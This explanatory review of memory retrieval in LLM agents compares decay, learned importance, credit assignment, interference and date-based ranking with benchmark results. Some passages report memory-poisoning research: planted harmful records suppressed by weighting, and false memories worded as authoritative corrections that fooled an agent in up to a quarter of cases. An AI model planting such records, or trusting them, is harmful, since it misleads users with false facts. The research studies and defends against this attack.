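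Memory Bear scored 74.39% on LoCoMo, against 66.88% for Mem0, a widely used memory system, and 72.90% for a model given the full conversation. In the same report, word-overlap scores range from 5.0 to 9.7 out of 100 for MemoryBank and from 28.6 to 48.9 for Mem0, depending on the type of question. MemoryOS, a system with several tiers of storage, has also outscored MemoryBank. These comparisons test whole systems, so they are poor evidence for Memory Bear's forgetting formula or against MemoryBank's forgetting curve. Memory Bear, for example, also extracts facts, links them in a graph and merges duplicates.

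### Adding strength or multiplying by it

A designer who wants a memory's strength to affect its ranking can add strength to similarity or multiply the two. ACT-R's rule is closer to Raaijmakers and Shiffrin's strength × similarity than to the sum in *Generative Agents*. Cao and colleagues give ACT-R's full activation as the base level plus a contribution from each cue in the present situation, but the base level is a logarithm, and adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original numbers.

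*Activation-Guided Graph Retrieval for Cognitive Memory Reconstruction in Language Model Systems* adds relevance, multiplied by an adjustable weight, to the logarithmic B. This can cause problems because the two are on different scales. If relevance is a cosine and the weight is 1, a perfect match adds only 1. A memory unused for a year has a B of −2.95, so the weight must be much larger for such a memory to have a realistic chance of being retrieved.

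*SYNAPSE* (2026) uses an ordinary weighted sum, with 0.5 for similarity of meaning, 0.3 for activation and 0.2 for a memory's position in a graph. Leaving out the graph term, three invented memories show how a sum and a product differ:

| Memory | Similarity | Strength | 0.5 × similarity + 0.3 × strength | Similarity × strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close match, faded | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.05 |
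| Loose match, strong | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| Unrelated, strong | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.00 |

When similarity and strength are multiplied, a value near zero for either one brings the whole score near zero. That would have helped in the previous section, where a sum with equal weights ranked Priya's allergy first for a question about a meeting. With a similarity of 0, the allergy would have scored 0 however recent and important it was. But low strength also pulls down the score of a relevant memory. The product ranks the faded memory far below a loose match, even though the faded memory is almost exactly what the question asks for.

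Sometimes a designer wants exactly that. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting is Not Always Bad*, use the product to repair a store into which someone has planted harmful records:

score = w × cos(q, m)

Each memory's retrieval score is multiplied by a weight w between 0 and 1, whereas ordinary dense retrieval in effect gives every memory a weight of 1. The system gradually lowers the weights of suspect memories and lets those of useful ones recover. This cut the success rate of attacks using one class of planted records by more than 95%, while the agents remained good at their normal tasks. The result is good evidence that a multiplied weight can suppress a record without deleting it, but it doesn't show whether old memories should fade, because the system lowers weights on suspicion rather than age.

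### How use reinforces itself

Retrieving a memory made Smallville's agents more likely to retrieve it again, and a strength that grows with use adds to this effect. The budget meeting shows how this can go wrong even in MemoryBank, where strength affects only survival. If t is counted in weeks, both venue records probably survive until 13 March. The assistant retrieves the Room 12 record because it is the closest match, which raises the record's S to 2 and resets its t to zero. A week later, its retention is 61%, while the Harbour Hall record, which the assistant has never retrieved, is down to 24%. The formula raises S after every recall, even one like this that gave the user the wrong room.

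When memories fade with time and strengthen with use, an agent can lose facts that are vital but rarely needed. An assistant may need to recall a user's allergy only twice a year, so that memory can fade between uses, while a favourite coffee order it recalls every morning keeps getting stronger.

*CAMeR* (Lai, 2026) builds this preference into the ranking. It multiplies every memory's weight by 0.99 in each round of conversation and adds 0.2 if the memory matches the user's question, up to a maximum of 1. The test for a match combines cosine similarity with keyword overlap. CAMeR then ranks memories by weight × cosine similarity. As Lai acknowledges, this means a perfect match with a weight near zero ranks below a moderate match that the system has often reinforced.

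CAMeR makes the loop less severe by strengthening every memory that matches, including those that don't reach the prompt, before ranking them. For example, a memory might start with a weight of 1 and match nothing for 99 rounds, then have a cosine of 0.9 with the question in round 100. Its weight has decayed to 0.37, but the match raises it to 0.57, so the memory scores 0.51 and ranks above one with full weight and a cosine of 0.4. If the same question had first come in round 150, the score would have been 0.38, and the less relevant memory would have ranked higher. A system that strengthens only the memories it puts in the prompt would not give the neglected memory this boost before ranking in either round.

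The boost is also so large that CAMeR can hardly distinguish a memory that matches one question in every 20 from one that matches every other question. The less-used memory loses 18% of its weight between matches and then gains 0.2, which takes it back to the maximum. Lai tested the system on 76 artificial memories over 100 rounds, with some topics coming up far more often than others. Ranking by weight × cosine instead of cosine alone raised retrieval precision by only 0.008. The paper sets the threshold for a match at 0.25, but its worked example treats memories with scores of 0.31 and 0.35 as failing to match.

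Edogun, Obigwe and Mehmood (2026), in *Compaction, decay and reinforcement in a two-tier conversational memory*, protect rare but vital facts by sorting memories into types. Facts about who the user is never decay. Facts about current matters fade exponentially with each turn, and passing states fade about 14 times faster. Each retrieval restores a fact's weight to 1 and lowers its decay rate by about 14%. When the weight falls below 0.1, the software moves the fact from the working store to an archive, where the agent can still find it. A fact about current matters stays in the working store for 46 turns if the agent never retrieves it. If the agent retrieves it ten times, it stays for 206 turns after the last retrieval. Rana, Hung and colleagues (2026), in *Oblivion*, also keep faded memories within reach, and treat forgetting as a loss of accessibility that a new cue or further use can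 reverse.

If retrieval strengthens memories, a system is harder to test because each question changes what it remembers. Edogun and colleagues asked their system 1,985 questions and made the software discard every change after use, so that earlier questions would not affect later answers.

### Whether decay helps

Forgetting saves space. *FadeMem* (2026) reports using 45% less storage by letting irrelevant details fade and merging related memories. Few experiments have isolated whether decay also improves what an agent recalls.

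In one of the more direct tests, Edogun and colleagues added a decay weight to their retrieval score, and the share of questions whose answers could be retrieved fell by 5.3 percentage points. They now use decay only to decide where a fact is stored, which has little effect on retrieval because the software searches the archive for every question. An earlier design searched the archive only when the working store returned nothing convincing, but they dropped that rule after testing it. Their system beat ordinary transcript retrieval on the four usual LoCoMo categories, by 71.4% to 64.6%, but they attribute the advantage mainly to converting phrases such as "two weekends ago" into dates when storing a fact.

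Other results are mixed. In *Caching for the Future* (2026), removing decay changed accuracy by at most 1.3 percentage points, both on questions about facts and on questions that required spotting outdated ones, but a separate measure of generalisation fell from +10.8 to +1.9. *ZenBrain* (2026) followed 1,000 stored facts for 30 days. With a pure Ebbinghaus curve, none were retrievable by day 7, while a store without decay kept them all. This shows how quickly exponential decay can remove facts that are never revisited. However, the experiment counted only which facts survived and did not test the argument for forgetting, which is that fewer old memories will crowd out or contradict the right one.

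The clearest benefit of decay comes from an experiment that applied it to records of how well different ways of using memories had worked, rather than to the memories themselves. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, built an agent that stores complete records of its past tasks. Before each new task, it either reads similar records as they are or has the model turn them into one of three kinds of temporary advice: actions to imitate, a plan, or mistakes to avoid. It chooses by looking up how well each option worked on similar tasks. It weights each past result by its similarity to the new task, multiplied by a recency factor raised to the power of the result's age. Wang and colleagues tried four values of the factor with Qwen3-Coder-Next on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop.

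| Recency factor | Steps for a result's weight to halve | ALFWorld success (%) | WebShop success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.980 | 34 | 90.0 | 48.7 |
| 0.990 | 69 | 87.3 | 44.7 |
| 0.998 | 346 | 96.0 | 54.0 |
| 1 (no decay) | never | 88.7 | 48.7 |

Very slow decay (0.998) did best on both benchmarks, beating no decay by 7.3 and 5.3 percentage points. But 0.990 did worse than the faster 0.980 on both, which is hard to explain if mild forgetting helps and fast forgetting hurts. Each figure is an average of only three runs, so chance may account for some of the differences, and the results support slow decay in general more strongly than 0.998 in particular.

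The recency factor did not affect how the agent ranked its records of past tasks. Wang and colleagues apply decay only to the feedback. A verdict such as "plans work best for this kind of task" can go out of date as the store grows, but the record it was based on may still be a useful example.

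## Importance learned from whether a memory helped

Smallville's importance ratings are guesses about future use, and the system never corrects them. For example, an assistant might never need the memory of Priya's allergy that it rated 8, but answer a question every week about a parking fee it rated 2. MemoryBank strengthens a memory after every recall, whether or not the memory helped. Several later systems wait until the agent has answered or acted, estimate which memories contributed, and adjust their scores. The quality of the new scores depends heavily on the accuracy of that estimate.

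### Credit from shared words

In the system that *MEMOIR* describes, each memory has an importance weight between 0 and 1 that grows when an answer appears to have used the memory. The software detects use by comparing words:

credit = distinct words found in both the memory and the answer / distinct words in the memory

It then updates every memory that was in the prompt:

new importance = min(1, old importance + 0.3 × credit / (rank + 1))

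Lower-ranked memories gain less for the same overlap. The software skips the update if the model was unsure of its answer. It treats the model as unsure when the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to each token is below 0.80.

Suppose the assistant retrieves the record "Priya is allergic to peanuts" five times while planning a conference dinner. The record has five distinct words and starts with an importance of 0. *MEMOIR* does not specify whether ranks start at 0 or 1, but this example starts them at 0, so the top memory gets full credit.

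| Place in the ranking | Answer | Confidence | Credit | Gain | Importance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third | Priya is allergic to peanuts. | 0.95 | 5/5 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Second | No, satay has peanuts and Priya is allergic. | 0.90 | 4/5 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| First | Priya might prefer fish. | 0.60 | none | 0 | 0.22 |
| First | Skip the brownies, they contain nuts. | 0.92 | 0/5 | 0 | 0.22 |
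| First | Priya is allergic to peanuts, so order lemon tart. | 0.94 | 5/5 | 0.30 | 0.52 |

The fourth answer depended on the record as much as the others did, but the rule gives no credit for it because the answer and the record share no words. *MEMOIR* acknowledges that the rule misses paraphrases, numbers and short pieces of evidence.

Importance enters the retrieval score as a multiplier:

score = similarity × (1 + 0.1 × relevance + importance) + 0.3 × BM25 − redundancy penalty + exploration bonus

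Similarity is cosine similarity, scaled to between 0 and 1 among the candidates. The full formula also has a recency term, but the experiments set its coefficient to zero. Because importance multiplies similarity, past credit can at most roughly double the similarity part of a memory's score.

The exploration bonus is for memories that have had few chances:

bonus = 0.05 × √(ln(1 + t) / (1 + n))

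Here t is the number of questions so far and n is how often the software has retrieved the memory. Suppose the allergy record has a scaled similarity of 0.5 to the next question, and a rival that the assistant has never retrieved has 0.7. Without the relevance, BM25 and redundancy terms, the allergy record's credit raises its score to 0.5 × 1.52 = 0.76, ahead of the rival's 0.70. After 100 questions, the bonus adds 0.04 to the allergy record's score and 0.11 to the rival's, which puts the rival ahead by 0.81 to 0.80. Retrieving the rival then shrinks its bonus to 0.08, so it drops behind again if it earns no credit.

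### What the feedback adds

*MEMOIR* tested the method on 1,905 LoCoMo questions, asked in order so that earlier answers could affect later retrieval. It measured evidence recall, the share of annotated evidence that appeared among the top five memories. Without feedback, the same retriever had a recall of 58.82%.

| Feedback | Change in recall (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Credit only | +0.42 | −0.12 to +0.96 |
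| Credit and exploration bonus | +1.13 | +0.21 to +2.05 |
| The same, with the confidence check | +1.50 | +0.41 to +2.59 |
| Credit based on the reference answers, with the bonus | +1.84 | +0.52 to +3.16 |

Credit alone made no clear difference. Even with access to the correct answers, the rule added less than two points, so detecting more accurately which memories were used would not have raised the total much. The gain was much larger on questions that combine several memories, at 7.17 points with the confidence check. The whole retriever scored 11.92 points higher than plain cosine ranking, but roughly ten of those points came from its other parts, such as lexical search. No arm of the experiment used the exploration bonus without credit, so it is hard to say how much of the 1.50 points came from learning.

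The importance weight never falls. Three variants that limited it, including one that let it decay with age, changed overall recall by less than half a point but lowered scores by 4.60 to 5.92 points on questions that combine memories. *MEMOIR* attributes the drop to facts that go unused for many sessions and then become necessary, the same kind of memory that decay put at risk in the previous section.

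LongMemEval gives each question its own fresh memory store, so feedback can't help there. The method's recall was 86.60%, against 86.40% for cosine ranking. Its accuracy with Llama-3.1-70B was 81.20%, 12 points above the best rival, but this can't be due to learned importance. On LoCoMo, it answered 58.70% of questions correctly with the same model, against 62.99% for the best rival, and only 41.23% with GPT-4o-mini. Its clearer advantage is that saving a memory takes about 7 milliseconds and no call to a language model, while a Smallville-style rating needs one call per memory.

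### Learning a rule that covers every memory

*In Prospect and Retrospect* (Tan, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes RMM, a system that uses the model's own citations to learn which memories to select. RMM first retrieves 20 memories by dense retrieval. A small reranker then adjusts the vectors of the question and the memories with two learned matrices, recomputes their similarity, and adds random noise so that lower-ranked memories are sometimes among the five selected for the prompt. The model writes its answer and cites the memories it used. Each cited memory earns a reward of +1, and each of the others in the prompt earns −1. The reinforcement-learning algorithm REINFORCE then updates the matrices so that selections with rewards above a set baseline become more likely.

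RMM learns a general way of comparing questions with memories rather than storing a rating for each memory, so what it learns from one citation can raise the score of a memory the agent has never retrieved. On LongMemEval, with the strongest of three embedding models, RMM answered 70.4% of questions correctly, compared with 63.6% for ordinary retrieval. Part of that gain comes from storing conversations by topic. With a weaker embedding model, ordinary retrieval scored 58.8%, storing by topic alone 59.6%, the reranker alone 60.2% and both together 61.2%. Training the embedding model directly on the same rewards cut accuracy to 31.0%, which Tan and colleagues attribute to having too little data for so many adjustable weights.

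Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Learn to Memorize*, keep the weighted sum from Smallville but let a small neural network set the weights:

score = g₁ × relevance + g₂ × importance + g₃ × recency + …

The network takes embeddings of the current situation and the memory, and outputs weights that sum to 1. Recency can therefore get a large weight when the agent looks up a meeting room and a small one when it looks up an allergy. No fixed set of weights could do this in the budget-meeting example. The full version adds a term for emotional similarity and several forms of recency.

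To train the network, the researchers keep only successful runs. They pair the top-ranked memory with the bottom one, the second with the second-last, and so on, and treat the higher-ranked memory in each pair as the better choice. Pairs further apart in the ranking get more weight. The method assumes that a successful agent ranked all its memories well, even those that had nothing to do with the success. Zhang and colleagues report that agents perform better with the whole framework, which also learns what to store and how to combine retrieved memories.

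### Learning from success and failure

An agent that carries out tasks often finds out whether it succeeded, so it can judge memories by results. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemRL*, store each past attempt with a description of its task and a learned value, Q. For a new task, the software first discards every memory whose task description falls below a similarity threshold. It then ranks the rest by a mix of similarity and value:

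score = (1 − λ) × z(similarity) + λ × z(Q)

The function z converts each number into standard deviations above or below the average candidate, and λ sets the balance. After the attempt, each memory in the prompt is updated from the reward r:

Q ← Q + α × (r − Q)

With α = 0.3, a starting value of 0, and rewards of +1 for success and −1 for failure, two successes raise Q to 0.30 and then 0.51, and one failure then lowers it to 0.06. A memory's Q can therefore fall, which *MEMOIR*'s rule does not allow.

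Across four benchmarks, the share of tasks the agent solved at least once over repeated passes was 3.8 percentage points higher on average than with MemP, the strongest competing memory system. In ALFWorld, a simulated household, the lead was 6.2 points. When the researchers froze the store and gave the agent new tasks, the average lead was 2.8 points, so the values partly carried over.

Cao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Remember Me, Refine Me*, delete memories based on whether they helped the agent succeed. Their system, ReMe, stores short lessons from past tasks and counts how often it retrieves each one and how many of those retrievals contribute to a success. It deletes a lesson after at least five retrievals if no more than half of them contributed to a success. The thresholds come from earlier work on agents that copy retrieved experience. With Qwen3-8B, ReMe raised the success rate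 on AppWorld from 14.97% without memory to 24.70%. In a separate test of tool use, adding deletion barely changed the average success rate (45.00% to 45.17%), but the share of tasks solved in at least one of four attempts rose from 64.66% to 68.00%.

A fixed threshold doesn't adjust for task difficulty. Suppose a lesson makes no difference and the agent succeeds on a quarter of its tasks, roughly its rate on AppWorld. If the software credits the lesson with every success, the lesson has about a 90% chance of having two or fewer successes after five retrievals and being deleted. Removing useless lessons does no harm, but the same rule would delete a lesson that raised success on very hard tasks from 10% to 40%. Deletion is also hard to undo. When *MEMOIR* tried two ways of pruning memories that seemed little use, an independent model judged that 63.6% and 83.9% of the deletions had lost information.

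### Dividing the credit

Any method that rates memories after use has no evidence about a memory the agent has never retrieved. If a few memories get ahead early by luck, they receive all the credit. *MEMOIR*'s bonus and RMM's noise both help other memories get retrieved, as does the version of MemRL in *Evolve Together, Fall into Place* (2026), which chooses memories at random 10% of the time. Each such trial uses a place in the prompt that a memory with a better record might have filled.

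Whether a memory was used is also a poor measure of whether it helped. In the budget meeting example, every correct answer strengthens the outdated record more than the correct one. With both venue records in the prompt, the agent correctly answers, "The budget meeting is now at Harbour Hall." That answer contains four of the seven distinct words in the outdated Room 12 record and four of the eight in the Harbour Hall record. The Room 12 record also ranks first, so the word-overlap rule raises its importance by 0.171 and that of the Harbour Hall record by 0.075. Ignoring common words such as "the" would not change which record gains more.

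*MEMOIR* handles outdated facts in a separate, optional step, where a language model judges whether a newer record replaces an older one. If so, the software retires the older record and gives the newer one at least half of the older one's importance. In a preliminary test, 24 such retirements prevented 68 of 82 retrievals of outdated records, with almost no change in overall recall.

Citations have a similar weakness, because RMM's reward doesn't depend on whether the answer was right. If the model cites the Room 12 record and sends the user there, the record still gets +1. Tan and colleagues checked the citations against a stronger model's judgments of which memories had been useful for the response, and the two agreed well, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 86.7%. That supports treating citations as a record of which memories the model used, but the model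 may have used them to produce a wrong answer.

Rewards for success avoid this problem but don't show which memory helped. The reimplementation in *Evolve Together, Fall into Place* puts up to five memories in the prompt and gives all of them the same +1 or −1, even if one contained the solution and the other four were irrelevant. Over many tasks, the irrelevant memories will also appear in failed tasks and lose value, but two memories that always appear together will always receive the same rewards.

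Zhang and colleagues show that if the model and the mix of tasks stay the same, Q approaches, on average, the reward the agent earns with the memory in its prompt. Even an accurate Q can mislead, because it doesn't measure how much the memory changed that reward. If an agent solves 90% of easy tasks anyway, an irrelevant memory retrieved for them will approach a value of 0.8, while a memory that lifts success on hard tasks from 10% to 50% will approach 0. The similarity filter helps because it mostly compares memories from tasks of the same kind.

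The direct way to measure a memory's contribution is to remove it and see whether the answer changes. *MEMOIR* also tested this method, and the resulting scores correlated slightly better with successful retrieval than word overlap did (0.493 against 0.447) but took ten times as long to compute. Both figures use the average score of the five retrieved memories, so they don't show whether either method identifies the right one. Removal also fails when two records contain the same fact, because removing either one leaves the answer unchanged and neither gets credit.

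### Counting without judging

Hu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Memory Index Evolution for Agents*, provide the most revealing comparison. Their method lowers the scores of memories that keep turning up, on the theory that they crowd out others:

adjusted score = similarity × (1 − 0.5 × n / (n + 3))

Here n is the number of penalties a memory has received. Three penalties cut its score by a quarter, and the total cut never exceeds half. The researchers compared three ways of choosing which retrieved memories to penalise. The simplest penalises all of them, so n is the number of times a memory has been retrieved. Another uses a language model to identify which memories had no bearing on the question. The last uses a model trained to imitate a stronger model's judgements.

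| Test and memory system | No penalty | Count all | Prompted model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo, BM25 (F1) | 17.73 | 18.27 | 18.40 | 19.04 |
| LoCoMo, Mem0 (F1) | 9.98 | 12.85 | 12.69 | 12.44 |
| GroupMem, MemoryOS (% correct) | 35.72 | 34.66 | 37.18 | 38.27 |

On LoCoMo, counting did about as well as asking a model, and it was the best method with Mem0. On GroupMem, which tests memory of workplace group chats, counting made MemoryOS worse, while the trained model improved it. A model's judgement seems to matter most when the agent needs the same memories repeatedly. In a closer analysis of LoCoMo, counting helped most when the agent had never retrieved the necessary evidence, and made results worse when the agent had already retrieved it many times.

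Hu and colleagues also tried penalising retrieved memories at random, at the same rate as the prompted model did. This recovered much of the gain from counting. Memories that are retrieved often still collect more penalties, so random penalties roughly track how often each memory is retrieved. The gain disappeared when the researchers shuffled the finished penalties among memories, and also when they reversed the rule and promoted frequently retrieved memories. The useful information was therefore how often each memory was retrieved, and the system could use it without knowing whether any memory had helped.

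This weakens many claims that a system has learned which memories matter, since a system could also improve recall after feedback by spreading retrieval more evenly. A convincing test would compare the learned scores with a plain retrieval count and with random choices at the same rate, and check that shuffling the scores among memories removes the benefit. *MEMOIR*'s exploration bonus, like the counting rule, favours memories with few past retrievals, so some of its 1.50-point gain may also come from more even retrieval.

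Counting leaves plenty of room for improvement. When Hu and colleagues used the answer key to penalise only the irrelevant memories in the top ten, recall rose by up to 5.4 points, compared with 1.5 for counting. Penalising the memories that contained the evidence lowered recall by up to 29.9 points, so misjudging which memories matter can lower recall by far more than judging correctly raises it.

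## When stored memories compete for retrieval

Some memories crowd others out of the prompt. In *Controlled Memory Interference in Continual LLM Agents*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) studied which kinds of memory do the most damage this way. They kept the question, the memory that answers it and the right decision fixed, and changed only the other memories in the store.

### Fifty trips and four kinds of rival

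The main experiment uses 50 scenarios from MemoryArena's travel-planning tasks, which concern a traveller's food, budget or accommodation. Suppose a traveller called Elena used to want private rooms but has switched to shared rooms for good. The agent has to book her a room in Lisbon, so the right decision is a shared room. Ding and colleagues add zero, two, four or eight memories of a single kind to each scenario. In Elena's case, they might look like this:

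| Kind of memory added | Relation to the decision | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Similar form and length, but no effect on the choice | Elena looked at the hotel's list of rooms. |
| Unrelated | A different person or subject | Marco likes window seats on trains. |
| Repeated history | More support for the old preference | Elena booked a private room in Porto. |
| Direct conflict | A rival value for the same choice | Elena wanted a whole flat in Rome. |

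For each question, the software retrieves the top three memories, using either BM25 or dense retrieval, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro decides from those three.

Ding and colleagues define plasticity as the share of cases in which the agent adopts a valid, lasting update, and stability as the share in which it keeps to an established state when the newer evidence concerns a single occasion. In a stability test, the memory store would record that Elena normally wants a private room but took a shared one last night because the hotel was full, and the agent would be asked what she usually wants. An agent that always followed the newest memory would have perfect plasticity and no stability, so neither score means much alone.

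The prompts made both tests easier than real work. They included instructions to use the latest stable update that applied in the plasticity test, and not to treat a temporary choice as the default in the stability test. The scores therefore measure how well the agent follows the right rule when given it. An agent booking a real trip has to work out which rule to follow from its memories.

### Which memories get in the way

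With no additions, plasticity was 0.84 and stability was 0.92. After eight additions, plasticity depended mostly on what the new memories were about:

| Eight additions | Plasticity, lexical retrieval | Plasticity, dense retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Unrelated | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Repeated history | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Direct conflict | 0.34 | 0.40 |

Under lexical retrieval, the agent made one fewer correct decision in 50 scenarios when eight unrelated memories were added. This is how a sorted list should behave, because weak competitors don't displace the top-ranked memory. Under Raaijmakers and Shiffrin's ratio rule, they would lower its chance of being retrieved. The agent made 17 fewer correct decisions with eight repeats of the old preference and 25 fewer with eight conflicting memories. With only 50 scenarios, the exact sizes of these two losses are uncertain, but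 their 95% confidence intervals, as proportions of scenarios, are 0.22 to 0.48 and 0.36 to 0.64, both far from zero.

Dense retrieval was more easily disrupted. Unrelated memories alone lowered its plasticity by 0.18, probably because notes about other travellers and bookings still have fairly similar embeddings. Ding and colleagues call this semantic crowding. When they reran the retrieval step with three other embedding models, the right memory reached the top three 22 to 68 percentage points less often with eight repeats, depending on the model, and 42 to 58 points less often with eight conflicting memories. One of the models, E5-Mistral, lost 32 points even with neutral additions.

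Two repeats lowered lexical plasticity to 0.50, and it stayed there with four and with eight. Once three records outrank the right memory, adding more can't make things worse, because only three are retrieved. The results therefore depend on this limit, which Ding and colleagues did not vary. A limit of ten, which other experiments use, could fit the right memory, the old preference and all eight additions into the prompt, and the model would then have to choose among them.

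The experiment gives little sign that resisting updates helps an agent keep established facts. Repeated history left stability at 0.92 under both retrieval methods, while plasticity fell by 0.34 under one and 0.46 under the other. Direct conflict under dense retrieval lowered both stability and plasticity, with stability dropping to 0.54.

A comparison of complete memory systems also showed no simple trade-off. *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (Ding and Wu, 2026) tested six systems on 56 short histories containing valid updates, rumours, weak challenges and other complications. It defines stability slightly differently, as accuracy when the agent should keep its existing memory because the new evidence is weak or unreliable.

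| Memory system | Plasticity (%) | Stability (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 91.1 | 85.7 |
| Cognee | 75.0 | 88.4 |
| LangMem | 63.4 | 67.0 |
| Graphiti | 58.9 | 66.1 |
| MemoryOS | 54.5 | 66.1 |
| Mem0 | 28.6 | 54.5 |

Systems that accepted updates well also tended to resist bad evidence well. Both scores include questions about where a fact came from and in what order things changed, so a system that loses these details does badly on both. This overlap could hide a trade-off between accepting updates and resisting bad evidence among systems of equal quality. The two best systems are consistent with such a trade-off, since A-MEM updates more readily and Cognee is more conservative.

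### Growth without rivalry

Ding and colleagues also expanded the store from 3 memories to 135, adding memories that were not chosen to compete with the right one. Lexical plasticity barely changed overall, from 0.52 to 0.53, though it dipped to 0.41 at 48 memories. Dense plasticity fell from 0.50 to 0.38, with a low of 0.31 at 90 memories. The confidence intervals at 3 and 135 memories overlap, but the drop is too large to dismiss. Averaged over both methods, plasticity fell by 0.055.

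Growing the store to 135 memories therefore reduced plasticity less than two targeted repeats did. The comparison isn't exact, because plasticity in the growth test started well below the other experiment's 0.84 and so had less room to fall.

Dense retrieval held up much better than lexical retrieval when the store filled up with old values of the same fact. Ding and colleagues built such histories from four other collections of changing facts. In PERMA, a user's favourite author changes from Leo Tolstoy to Astrid Lindgren, and in LongMemEval, a mortgage approval rises from $350,000 to $400,000. In HorizonBench, a user stops wanting answers in bullet points, and in MEME, a user changes vehicles. As the old values accumulated, lexical plasticity fell by 0.72 to 0.94, depending on the collection, while dense plasticity fell by only 0.04 to 0.12. Dense retrieval had been about as vulnerable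 as lexical retrieval in the travel scenarios, so some of its weakness there may come from the way the travel memories are written.

Part of the lexical collapse may come from a detail of BM25. A common version of its rarity weight is

IDF(t) = ln[(N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)]

where N is the number of records and n is the number that contain the word t. The weight turns negative once more than half the records contain the word. If 100 of 135 records mention a vehicle, "vehicle" has a weight of ln(35.5 / 100.5), or −1.04, and sharing that word with the question lowers a record's score. Programs deal with this in different ways. Ding and colleagues note that the BM25 in their baseline can produce negative weights, while the one they wrote for their own retrieval method keeps them positive. They don't report how much this changed the results.

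### Failing to retrieve and failing to use

An agent that books Elena a private room may never have received the memory of her new preference, or it may have received it and ignored it. Ding and colleagues separate the two with a simple product:

P(right decision) = P(right memory retrieved) × P(right decision, if retrieved)

The equation is exact here because the scoring counts every decision made without the right memory as a failure, even a lucky guess. Converted into numbers of scenarios out of 50, the results with eight additions are:

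| Eight additions | Lexical: right memory retrieved | Lexical: and right decision | Dense: right memory retrieved | Dense: and right decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 50 | 42 | 46 | 40 |
| Unrelated | 50 | 41 | 41 | 33 |
| Repeated history | 33 | 25 | 24 | 19 |
| Direct conflict | 17 | 17 | 27 | 20 |

The clearest case is direct conflict under lexical retrieval, where the right memory reached the prompt in only 17 of 50 scenarios. The other 33 prompts contained competing memories but not the right one. The model decided correctly in all 17 scenarios where it received the right memory, even though those prompts also contained a competitor.

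Ding and colleagues conclude that dense retrieval fails at both stages, but judging by the counts, retrieval seems to matter far more. Before repeats or conflicting memories were added, the model decided correctly in 84% of scenarios. If it had kept that rate whenever it received the right memory, dense retrieval would have led to about 20 right decisions instead of 19 with eight repeats, and about 23 instead of 20 with eight conflicting memories. Failed retrieval thus explains about 22 of the 23 right decisions lost to repetition and 19 of the 22 lost to conflict. These estimates are rough, since the scenarios in which the right memory is still retrieved may also be easier to decide.

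The repeated memories also show that checking the prompt for wrong values isn't enough. Under lexical retrieval, the prompt in 17 of the 50 scenarios contained neither the right memory nor a labelled competitor. The researchers did not label repeats of the old preference as competitors, and those repeats presumably took all three places.

Whether an agent uses the right memory depends on its model and the task. Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) found in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* that replacing one unrelated memory in the prompt with an obsolete one cut one model's accuracy from 100% to 44.6% and another's to 87.8%. Other agents may therefore not match DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 17 correct decisions out of 17.

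### How a false memory is worded

In another test, Ding and colleagues planted a false memory among 24 and varied its wording. They used the smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash model and ran 100 cases for each combination of wording and retrieval method.

| Wording of the misleading memory | Accepted, lexical (%) | Accepted, dense (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary background (control) | 2 | 0 |
| A recent mention | 2 | 0 |
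| A lasting update | 23 | 12 |
| An authoritative correction | 26 | 14 |

In Elena's case, "Elena recently stayed in a whole flat" would have had almost no effect, while "Correction: Elena's room preference is now a whole flat" would have fooled the agent in up to a quarter of cases. The model could not check who wrote the correction. It could judge the memory's authority only by its wording, and anyone able to write to the store can word a memory as a correction.

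Ding and colleagues conclude that claimed authority drives acceptance and that recency alone has a negligible effect, but their results on the four other collections don't support the claim about recency. In those collections, they planted one false value that was merely recent, three repeated ones, or one that claimed to be the latest update.

| Collection | Recent: lexical / dense (%) | Repeated: lexical / dense (%) | Latest update: lexical / dense (%) |
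|---|---|---|---|
| PERMA | 36 / 6 | 46 / 47 | 86 / 81 |
| LongMemEval | 44 / 21 | 52 / 85 | 49 / 75 |
| HorizonBench | 47 / 12 | 60 / 92 | 59 / 78 |
| MEME | 43 / 6 | 48 / 37 | 93 / 77 |

Recency alone misled the agent in 6% to 47% of cases. With dense retrieval on LongMemEval and HorizonBench, stating a false claim three times misled the agent more often than calling it the latest update. The travel result is therefore good evidence that wording matters, but it doesn't show that agents are safe from false memories that make no claim to authority.

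### Ranking by date

None of these experiments tests a recency term like the one in *Generative Agents*. The two basic retrieval methods index only the text of each memory, and the answering model sees only text. The records have timestamps, but the ranking does not use them, so a memory can seem recent only if its text suggests that it is.

Murshed (2026), in *StaleBench*, added dates to the score. The benchmark contains Wikidata facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as the team a cyclist rides for. Its test set has 468 of these facts. The store holds every version of each fact, and each question is about the current one. Old and new versions both name the cyclist, so similarity does little to distinguish them. One remedy adds a weighted recency term to similarity, as in Smallville. Another takes the records most similar to the question and puts the newest first.

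Murshed also ran a harder version in which the first statement about a person or team gives the full name and later ones use a short form, such as "Ebrard" for the politician Marcelo Ebrard. The question still uses the full name, so it most resembles the oldest statement.

| Ranking method | Current fact first, full names (%) | Current fact first, short names (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 40.0 | 6.2 |
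| BM25, then newest first | 93.6 | 72.6 |
| Cosine | 46.4 | 11.1 |
| Cosine plus recency term | 78.4 | 41.9 |
| Cosine, then newest first | 92.5 | 73.7 |

The recency term helped a great deal, so Ding and colleagues might have measured a smaller fall in plasticity if the score had included dates. But even with the recency term and full names, an outdated version still ranked first for 20.3% of questions. In a weighted sum, a small advantage in similarity can outweigh a later date. Sorting the closest matches by date prevents this, as long as the current version is among them.

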